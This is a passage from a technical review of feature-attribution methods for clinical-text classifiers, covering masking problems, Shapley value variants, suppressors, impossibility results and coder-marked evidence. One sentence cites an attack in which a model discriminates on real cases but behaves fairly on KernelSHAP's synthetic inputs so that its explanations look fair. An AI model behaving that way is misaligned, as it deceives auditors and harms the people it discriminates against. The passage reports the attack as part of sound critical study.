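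Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model is trained on complete texts, so its output for an incomplete text depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training. Importance scores computed from those outputs depend on the same accidents. A user who sees a highlighted word assumes the model learned to use it as evidence, but the highlight may instead reflect how the model happens to treat incomplete text.

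Miok and colleagues show how strange these outputs can be. They wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to produce 500 copies with random words missing. The model gave 86 of the copies (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One that scored 0.778 described a patient "with type diabetes" and listed vital signs and laboratory tests without results. Some of the high-scoring copies had only ten tokens left.

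Miok and colleagues do not give the model's output for the intact note, so it is unclear whether the model was wrong to be confident about these fragments. If the output for the intact note was 0.95, then 0.778 is a sensible reduction. Even the intact note was unfamiliar to the model, because it describes a patient with chest pain and the model had learned from patients with kidney stones. But LIME fits its explanation to these 500 outputs. If many of them are arbitrary, the scores will be partly arbitrary too, and readers will not be able to tell from the coloured note.

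Madsen and colleagues found better evidence of the problem in experiments with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They masked every word, which left only the length of the text as information. A model should then do about as well as one that always predicts the most common label, but models with ordinary training did worse. RoBERTa's initial training masks only about 15% of the tokens, while a full deletion test eventually masks all of them.

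The objection is less serious for small deletions. Removing one word from a 1,000-word summary is hardly more disruptive than a typing error, and typing errors are common in clinical notes. The objection is serious for the later steps of a deletion test and for the nearly empty texts that KernelSHAP weights heavily. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde therefore treat their 50% condition as a stress test and warn that its results may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

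### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose a better way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods and found that some produce stranger texts than others. Edin and colleagues followed their recommendation to use the mask token, except with GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they used an end-of-text token instead. A better replacement reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because if a model was not trained on heavily masked notes, they will differ from its training data whichever token fills the gaps.

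Another remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the supposedly important words from the training texts and trains a new model on the remaining text. If the new model does much worse than one trained with random words missing, the deleted words were important. Retraining makes the masked texts familiar to the model, but the test now applies to a different model from the one the hospital uses. Madsen and colleagues also point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the pattern of deletions can reveal the correct label, because the explanation used to choose the deletions was computed for that label.

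Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both prefer to include masked text in the original training so that the model learns to handle it. Madsen and colleagues leave half of the texts in each training batch complete and mask a random share of the words, from 0 to 100 percent, in each of the others. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on artificial question-answering tasks.

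They also use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts are still unusual inputs for the model. The test compares the model's internal numbers for each masked text with those for masked validation texts. It flagged the masked texts for models with ordinary training but rarely did so after the new training. They run the deletion test only after this check, and they recalculate the attribution scores after every round of masking. Recalculating should be especially useful for clinical notes, because masking one mention of a diagnosis may make another mention important.

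Two of the 16 datasets, on anaemia and diabetes, come from MIMIC-III, an older public database of intensive-care records. The table places each explanation on a scale from random masking to an ideal explanation. With an ideal explanation, masking the highest-ranked words would immediately reduce the model to its fully masked performance.

| Explanation | Anaemia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 52% | 91% |
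| Integrated gradients, signs kept | 162% | 116% |
| Masking each token in turn, signs kept | 165% | 193% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values, with retraining | 13% | 26% |

Results can exceed 100% because signed scores identify the words that support a particular label. Masking those words first leaves the evidence for the opposite label, so the model does worse than it would with no words at all. The first two rows come from the same method and differ only in whether the developer kept the signs. This choice has a large effect, but papers often don't mention it.

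These are the best results in these studies for token scores on hospital notes. For these two models, the highlighted words clearly drive the output. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the diabetes task depends on only a few critical words, because even absolute scores do so well on it. That fits the steep early drop in the kidney-stone summaries. The last row comes from an earlier retraining study and is not closely comparable with the others, because the models differ and its margins of error are wide.

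The remedy has limits. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier can't use this method without retraining the model, and the results would describe the retrained model rather than the one it bought. The statistical test can detect unusual texts but can't prove that a text is ordinary. Madsen and colleagues could not show directly that their training makes explanations more faithful, because they consider the faithfulness test invalid for models with ordinary training and so had no baseline. Their method also requires a mask token, which many of the newest language models lack.

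A masked note can still be ambiguous even if the model was trained on similar notes. If "no" is hidden in "no pneumonia", a model with this training should treat the gap as an unknown word, which might have been "no", "severe" or "resolving". Its output would then be roughly an average over those possibilities. This is close to what Lundberg and Lee intended a missing token to mean, and it makes the drop in output easier to interpret. But the drop then compares the patient with a mixture of patients, some of whom have pneumonia, in proportions that depend on the hospital whose notes were used to train the model.

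## Does a high score show a cause?

The urologist who sees "cystoscopy" in red may well ask whether the examination caused the long stay. "Cause" can mean several things here, and it helps to separate three questions:

1. Does changing this word change the model's output?
2. Which steps inside the model produce the output?
3. Does what the word describes affect the patient?

A developer can test whether a word affects the classifier's output by editing the note and running the model again. To learn about the model's internal steps, someone has to alter the numbers inside the network while it processes the note. Whether the examination affects the patient is a medical question that requires a trial or a careful study of patients. Experiments on the classifier can't answer it, because editing a note doesn't change the patient's hospital stay.

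SHAP and integrated gradients address only the question about the word, and only indirectly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a Shapley value averages many effects, only one of which is the effect of changing one feature in the actual input. That is why "pneumonia" scored +0.45 in the toy classifier for "no pneumonia", although deleting it lowered the output by only 0.10. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a word matters in some partly masked version of the note, but weaker evidence that it matters in the note as the doctor wrote it.

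### Two words that always appear together

Scores for correlated words also depend on how the method treats the words it leaves out. Suppose that half of all summaries contain both "ureteral" and "stent", and the other half contain neither. The classifier looks only at "stent", so its output is

$$f=x_1$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if "stent" appears and $x_2$ is 1 if "ureteral" appears. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this function to compare two definitions of $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known:

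$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The observational version averages over the notes that share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values fixed and fills in the missing features ($\bar S$) from the whole collection of notes, including notes that don't match. For a summary that contains both words, the results are:

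| Known words | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "stent" | 1 | 1 |
| "ureteral" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row for "ureteral". Someone who knows that a summary contains "ureteral" can infer that it contains "stent", so the observational average is 1. The interventional average does not use that link, so it stays at 0.5.

In the observational version, whichever word joins first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.25 over the two orders. In the interventional version, "stent" adds 0.5 in either order and "ureteral" adds nothing, so "stent" scores 0.5 and "ureteral" scores 0.

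Janzing and colleagues regard the observational result as a mistake because the model ignores "ureteral". They distinguish a real patient's features from the numbers that enter the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, however the patient's features affect one another, and a developer can change one number without changing the others. They therefore favor the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP observationally and used the interventional average as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional average was already correct, and they warn against attempts to "improve" it.

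For text, SHAP with a mask symbol usually works like the interventional version, because the software inserts the same symbol whatever the other words are. But a classifier trained on many masked notes, as Madsen and colleagues recommend, may learn to infer a hidden "stent" from a visible "ureteral". "Ureteral" would then get a positive score, even though the classifier never needs it in a complete note. Training on masked notes can therefore make SHAP scores more like the observational version, even as it makes deletion tests more trustworthy.

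### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They tried both on two problems that did not involve text.

The first was a model that predicts whether people will default on a loan. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and reset up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This makes sense because the observational ranking can give credit to features that the model doesn't use, and resetting those doesn't change the prediction.

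The other problem was finding genes that determine how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus random noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational scores found more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes the model had left out. The interventional scores did better when Chen and colleagues switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

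The leukaemia result supports using the observational version to list candidates for laboratory testing. It gives much weaker support for reading the scores as causes. A gene with no effect on the response also gets credit if it correlates with one that has an effect, and the simulation, unlike hospital data, had no treatment decisions to distort the results.

In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 people, using a linear model that did not include body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features in the model. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because a model may depend on a sensitive characteristic through its correlates, even after the developers have removed the characteristic itself.

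Kumar and colleagues are more concerned about the choice, which they call a "catch-22". The observational version requires a model of how all the features relate to one another, and adding a redundant feature changes its results. Suppose that knowing "fever" alone raises the expected output by 0.2, knowing "sepsis" alone raises it by 0.4, and knowing both also raises it by 0.4. "Fever" then scores 0.1 and "sepsis" 0.3. Adding a second "sepsis" that always accompanies the first lowers the score for "fever" to 0.07 and gives each "sepsis" about 0.17, or 0.33 together. The copy adds no information about any patient but reduces the score for "fever" by a third, which is a serious drawback in notes where half the text is pasted.

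The interventional version avoids modelling the relations between features but, like a deletion test, it gives the model unfamiliar inputs, such as a pregnant man. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. An attacker can build a model that discriminates illegally in real cases but not in the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so that its explanations look fair.

I'd be tempted to call this a draw, but for a hospital checking a classifier the interventional version seems the better default. 

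### Adding causal knowledge

Both versions lack any information about which features cause which. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose to supply it. They define

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

where $do$ means that somebody actively sets the features in $S$ in the real world and everything downstream changes accordingly. Take the function $f=x_1$ again, but let $x_1$ stand for fever and $x_2$ for infection, which always occur together in this invented hospital. The model uses fever and ignores infection. For a patient with both, the scores are:

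| Version | Fever | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if infection causes fever | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if fever causes infection or something else causes both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal, if infection causes fever | 0 | 0.5 |

If infection causes fever, giving someone the infection also gives them the fever, which raises the model's output. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect, and their method reports it separately from direct effects. The asymmetric version in the last row counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so it assigns all the credit to infection. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions may depend on the context.

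Every row describes the same model and the same patient, and every pair of scores adds up to 0.5. A reader who doesn't know which version the software used can't tell whether a score of 0 means that the model ignores a feature or that the feature's contribution has been assigned to a cause further back. All five rows also explain only the model's prediction. Even the causal versions measure how much infection raises the model's output, which doesn't show that infection keeps the patient in hospital.

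The obvious drawback is that someone has to know the causal structure. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it from the data with a standard procedure, the PC algorithm, instead of asking experts. This only partly solves the problem because, as Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley*, we generally can't determine what causes what from observations alone.

Nobody has a causal diagram for 512 tokens of a clinical note. The word "infection" doesn't cause the word "fever" in the way that an infection causes a fever, since a doctor may write either word without the other. These methods are probably better suited to variables already extracted from notes than to the words themselves.

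### Words that correct other words

A feature can improve a model's predictions without having any relation to the outcome. Statisticians call it a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The outcome $z$ is either 1 or −1. One feature measures it with a distortion $d$, and the other measures only the distortion:

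$$x_1=z+d\qquad x_2=d\qquad f=x_1-x_2=z$$

The model subtracts the distortion and predicts perfectly. If $z=1$ and $d=2$, then $x_1=3$, $x_2=2$, and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, SHAP and integrated gradients both give $x_1$ a score of +3 and $x_2$ a score of −2. But $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome, and a model that had only $x_2$ would do no better than chance.

The −2 correctly describes how the model uses $x_2$. If a developer sets $x_2$ to zero and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output rises from 1 to 3, so a deletion test would confirm that $x_2$ matters. But the −2 is wrong as a statement about the patient, because $x_2$ is not evidence against the outcome. Even the claim that the model uses $x_2$ needs qualification, because if the distortion grows from 2 to 3, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same.

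The observational version still gives the suppressor a score, but with the opposite sign. If $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the observational score of $x_2$ is about +0.18.

Martin and Haufe have a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, the reading is

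$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is grams of carbohydrate, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and $U$ is noise. Leaving out the noise, a reading of 129 fits a diabetic who ate 10 grams and a healthy person who ate 110. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely *for a given reading*, and ordinary Shapley values give it a negative score. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

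Their remedy, cc-Shapley, measures how informative a feature is when somebody sets the other features instead of merely observing them:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. That score is right for someone studying diabetes, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a classifier responds to the word "non-fasting", because the classifier should respond to that word. The formula also needs a causal diagram, as does the method of Heskes and colleagues.

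Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want attribution methods to satisfy the statistical association property, which means that a feature gets a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP as it is normally computed all fail this condition. Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary for most of the purposes people use attribution for, including checking models and finding treatments. That seems right for finding treatments but too strict for checking models, since a developer has good reason to want to see a suppressor (a feature that helps the model predict despite having no association with the outcome itself) that could fail if the hospital changed how it measures something.

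It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data, and give the example of age, which a model may need only for interpreting blood pressure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations with SHAP, LIME and several other methods, but describes its practical extent as hard to estimate. Clinical notes probably contain many suppressors, because doctors often write down why a reading is misleading. "Haemolysed", for instance, means that blood cells burst in the sample and raised its potassium level. A classifier that accounts for this would lower its estimated probability of kidney trouble when it reads the word, although the damage to the sample has no effect on the patient's kidneys.

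### When asthma seems to protect

Among the pneumonia patients in one project, asthma was associated with a lower risk of death but did not cause it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which tried in the 1990s to predict which patients would die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. The models used coded records, not notes, and one of them learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

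Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there was good enough that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that patients with asthma would die at a rate of 15% under ordinary care and 6% under intensive care. If nearly all the patients with asthma go to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of about 6% for them, and an accurate model will associate asthma with a risk about 4 percentage points lower. A negative score for "asthma" would then be faithful to a model that fits the data. But if the hospital used the prediction to send these patients home, their risk would be at least 15%.

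A better calculation on the same records can't fix this, because estimating what asthma does under ordinary care requires data on patients with asthma who received ordinary care, and the hospitals had very few. A different version of the Shapley value wouldn't help either if the records leave out the treatment.

Top-scoring words can also mislead anyone who searches them for treatments. Haufe and colleagues point out that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the disease. If the word "febrile" raises a classifier's predicted risk of death, paracetamol may lower both the fever and the prediction while the infection stays as bad as before.

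### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution scores can describe a model's output incorrectly. In the cases discussed so far, the scores described the output correctly, though it was not always the output the reader had in mind.

Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. A small example shows where the trouble comes from. Two models use a single laboratory value, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1:

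$$f_A=0.5x\qquad f_B=1.5x-x^2$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ go from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 for the patient, so by completeness the score is +0.5 for each. If the patient's value rises to 1.2, $f_A$ rises to 0.60 and $f_B$ falls to 0.36. A reader who has only the score can't tell whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this with two assumptions:

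- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of several straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

They treat the user as someone running a test, for example to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates in the worst case for each of the two answers. The theorem states that, for any test based only on the scores,

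$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Without further knowledge about the model, nobody can guarantee that the scores beat random guessing. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to the results, but the scores alone don't support that conclusion.

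The theorem is about the worst case, so models trained on data might not have the same problem. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images, where the features were individual pixels.

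None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't carry over directly because a token that is either present or masked has no continuous range of values. Integrated gradients does work in a continuous space of embeddings, but a small step in that space isn't an edit a doctor could make. Other results suggest that importance scores can also mislead when features are yes-or-no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of such features, Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature counts as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

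In deletion tests by Madsen and colleagues, however, masking the top-scoring words damaged the predictions for anaemia and diabetes far more than masking random words did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a method without a guarantee can still work well on two particular models. But it does mean "no better than random guessing" would be a poor description of attribution on clinical notes in general.

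Attribution scores are still reliable for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently tiny change. Anyone who can run the model can also test the change they care about directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. Tests on text often need far fewer runs. A urologist who wants to know what the classifier would have predicted without "cystoscopy" needs only one extra run.

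*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative to someone who knows the prediction and a broad class of functions that the model might belong to. The explanation is informative if it narrows that class to a simpler one. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model can be a decision tree of any size, but informative when the tree must be shallow. Gradients become informative if the function is smooth enough.

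Developers could also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds for every input in a neighbourhood. The theory covers tabular data, but a similar guarantee for clinical notes could be that the same words still score highest when someone rephrases the sentence. I don't think any of the usual displays come with such a guarantee.

Correlated features also limit what a ranking can show when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. If two features are interchangeable, some training runs will produce models that rely more on one and some will produce models that rely more on the other, so a ranking that never changes must be wrong about some of the models. They found unstable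 rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they suggest averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. If "creatinine" and "renal failure" swap places whenever a hospital retrains its classifier, their order reflects the training run rather than anything about kidneys.

### Changing one fact in a note

Researchers can test what a model would have predicted for a different patient by writing a second note that differs in one fact. Masking a word is a cruder test. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. Human editors rewrote each review to change only one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the noise. The difference between a classifier's outputs for the two versions directly measures how that aspect affects the classifier, and researchers can check explanation methods against it.

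Clinical notes are harder to edit than restaurant reviews. Pneumonia may appear in the diagnosis, the X-ray report and the list of antibiotics. If the editor changes only the diagnosis, the new note contradicts itself. If the editor also removes the antibiotics, the comparison measures the combined effect of pneumonia and its treatment. Choosing between these edits requires a view about what causes what, and careful editors could disagree.

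Pairs like this would still be more useful to a hospital than most token scores, because they match the questions clinicians ask. They can also distinguish the two toy models for "no pneumonia", which attribution could not. Deleting "no" raises the output by 0.70 in the model that handles negation and by 0.35 in the one that doesn't. Changing "fever" to "no fever" would leave the first model's output unchanged and lower the second's. But even a perfect pair only measures how a described fact affects the classifier, so it can't show how that fact affects a patient.

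### Evidence about internal steps

Neither editing notes nor scoring tokens can show how the model gets from the words to the output. Examining its hidden activations helps, but isn't enough either. In the prompt-based dementia model, a simple classifier could recover the diagnosis from the activations at the blank in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the model used that information.

To show that a model uses some internal information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes too. They can set an internal feature to zero (ablation), push it up or down (steering), or replace it with its value from a run on a different text. Individual numbers inside a network are awkward to target because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses these numbers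 as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to such features in a ModernBERT classifier that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patients' research data. They combined six attribution methods and trained another network to produce explanations that are stable, concentrated on few features and close to the methods' weighted average. One of the six methods switches features off, but they judged the final explanations on stability and concentration, neither of which tests whether changing a highlighted feature would change the diagnosis.

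Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran that kind of test on film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score the features. Then they steered each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

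| Probe and score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP had a weak but statistically significant relation to how much a feature mattered, but no significant relation to whether the feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. On the neural-network probe, SHAP and integrated gradients agreed with each other much better than either did with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that both are right.

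Averaging probably explains part of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the evaluated reviews and its mean in the background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The raw weights keep their sign, and they did predict direction. SHAP scores for single reviews predicted direction a little better than the averaged scores, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

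Another limitation is that SHAP explained the probe, while the steering measured GPT-2. The probe may rely on information that GPT-2 carries but doesn't use to choose its next word. If so, even perfect SHAP scores for the probe would match the steering results poorly. The result is a reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the underlying language model. It is weaker evidence about SHAP applied to the tokens of a clinical classifier, where the model being explained is also the one being tested.

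Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews and checked whether the scores picked out the internal features that had changed. SHAP identified these features well when they added a clause with a clear sentiment (AUROC 0.79). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, SHAP did hardly better than chance (0.52), although GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77 of 100 cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, but none enough to stand out.

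## Do explanations that match medical evidence show how the model decides?

An explanation can highlight the words an expert would have picked even if the model doesn't decide as an expert would. Medical coding is the best place to test this because professional coders have marked the words in real notes that justify each code. Researchers can measure how well the highlights match this evidence instead of asking people for their impressions.

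### One explanation per code

After a hospital stay, a coder reads the patient's notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The older version, ICD-9, has about 14,000 codes, while the US version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 for diagnoses alone. A discharge summary in MIMIC-III averages about 1,500 tokens and 16 codes. Each code needs its own explanation because different words justify different codes, such as those for hypertension and asthma.

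An early design that provides one came from Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Their model, CAML, turns each position $n$ in the summary into a vector $h_n$ that represents the words around it. For each code $\ell$ it then computes

$$\alpha_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell)\qquad v_\ell=\sum_n\alpha_{\ell,n}h_n$$

$H$ contains all the vectors $h_n$, and $u_\ell$ is a vector that the model learns for the code. The softmax function converts the similarity between each $h_n$ and $u_\ell$ into an attention weight. CAML predicts the code from $v_\ell$, the weighted average of the vectors $h_n$, and uses the stretch of text with the largest weight as the explanation.

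To test these explanations, a physician judged text snippets for 100 predicted codes without knowing which of four methods had picked each snippet. Each snippet had four words plus five words of context on either side. One method used no classifier and picked the words in the summary most similar to the code's official description.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
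| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The search did about as well as CAML's attention, even though its snippets can't contain information about how CAML decides. The physician's approval of a snippet therefore can't be evidence of how CAML decides. Mullenbach and colleagues note that they left out the cases where the search found nothing, about 12% of all note-code pairs. This makes the search look more useful than it is, but it doesn't change the conclusion about CAML.

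One of their examples suggests that a model may use a passage even when a physician rejects it as an explanation. For the code "systolic heart failure", the search picked a passage saying that the systolic pressure in the lung artery was normal, while CAML's attention picked one about a leaking heart valve. The physician accepted neither, but leaking valves are common in heart failure, so CAML may have used that passage.

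*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) outlines a later dispute over attention-based explanations. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention can give misleading explanations. Wiegreffe, who had worked on CAML, and Pinter replied that year that such explanations are often plausible even when they aren't faithful.

### Evidence marked by professional coders

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public set of notes in which experts had marked the evidence for each code. Professional coders hired for the project worked through part of MIMIC-III again and marked 3,934 evidence spans in the records of 302 hospital stays. For 52 of these stays, a second team coded the doctors' fees and marked another 5,563 spans. The first team marked enough evidence to justify each code, while the second tried to mark all of it. The spans average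 about two tokens in length.

Researchers measure the overlap between highlights and spans with an F1 score. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the coders marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted, and

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A low score doesn't always mean the highlights are bad. If a summary contains "hypertension" four times and the coder marked only the first, a method that highlights all four has a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 40%.

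Experts don't always mark the same words as evidence. When two hospital coders marked the same three charts independently, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had often marked the same fact in different places, and their agreement rose to 0.97 after they discussed their differences. Some of the final marks are still odd. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found that one mark for a history of smoking covered only "in the distant past" and left out the preceding words about smoking.

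Cheng and colleagues also used the marks for training. They added a penalty to the training objective that grows as a classifier's attention departs from the marked evidence:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{codes}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}(a,y_{\text{evidence}})$$

Here $a$ is the attention, $y_{\text{evidence}}$ is the marked evidence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the F1 of the attention from 36.2 to 43.0 on the test summaries. The F1 of the codes hardly changed on the notes held out for tuning, at 58.3 without the evidence and 58.1 with all of it. Two equally accurate models can still rely on different words, but the simplest interpretation is that the training changed which words were highlighted and left most of the decisions unchanged.

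### Five training strategies and ten seeds

The most detailed experiment on this question dates from 2024. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, wanted explanations that match the coders' evidence without training on it. (Edin also led the work on normalised AOPC.) They trained a transformer called PLM-ICD, slightly modified, in five ways:

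- Ordinary training on the codes alone.
- Training with the attention penalty of Cheng and colleagues.
- Input gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients so that the model depends less on small changes to any word.
- Projected gradient descent, which adds small amounts of noise to the embeddings, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and trains the model to withstand it.
- Token masking, which finds about 90% of the input that the software can hide with little effect, and trains the model to give the same output without it.

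The last three strategies should discourage a model from using irrelevant words. For each strategy, Edin and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points, called seeds, and tested their explanations on 61 discharge summaries. All five strategies produced nearly equal coding accuracy, with average F1 scores between 67.5 and 68.1.

They also introduced a new explanation method, AttInGrad, which multiplies two existing scores. For code $j$ and token $i$, the score is

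$$s_{ji}=A_{ji}\cdot\left\lVert X_i\odot\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i}(X)\right\rVert_2$$

AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight, $A_{ji}$, by its input-times-gradient score. That score is the length of the vector produced by multiplying each number in the token's embedding $X_i$ by its gradient. A token needs high values for both factors to score well. Suppose a bracket has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.01, while "endocarditis" has 0.10 and 0.20. Attention alone would rank the bracket first, but AttInGrad ranks "endocarditis" first, with 0.020 against 0.003. Because a length is never negative, AttInGrad can't show whether a token raises or lowers the model's output.

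The table gives the F1 against the marked evidence for two of the five strategies, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds.

| Explanation | Ordinary training | Attention trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |

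Random scores reach an F1 of 0.4, so all of these methods find a good deal of the evidence. With ordinary training, AttInGrad comes within a point of the attention trained on the evidence. It still needs some marked notes, because the researchers used them to set the score above which a token counts as highlighted. KernelSHAP and LIME took about 45 minutes per summary on a high-end graphics card, so Edin and colleagues tried them on only one model. KernelSHAP reached 21.5 and LIME 36.1, compared with 39.9 for AttInGrad on the same model.

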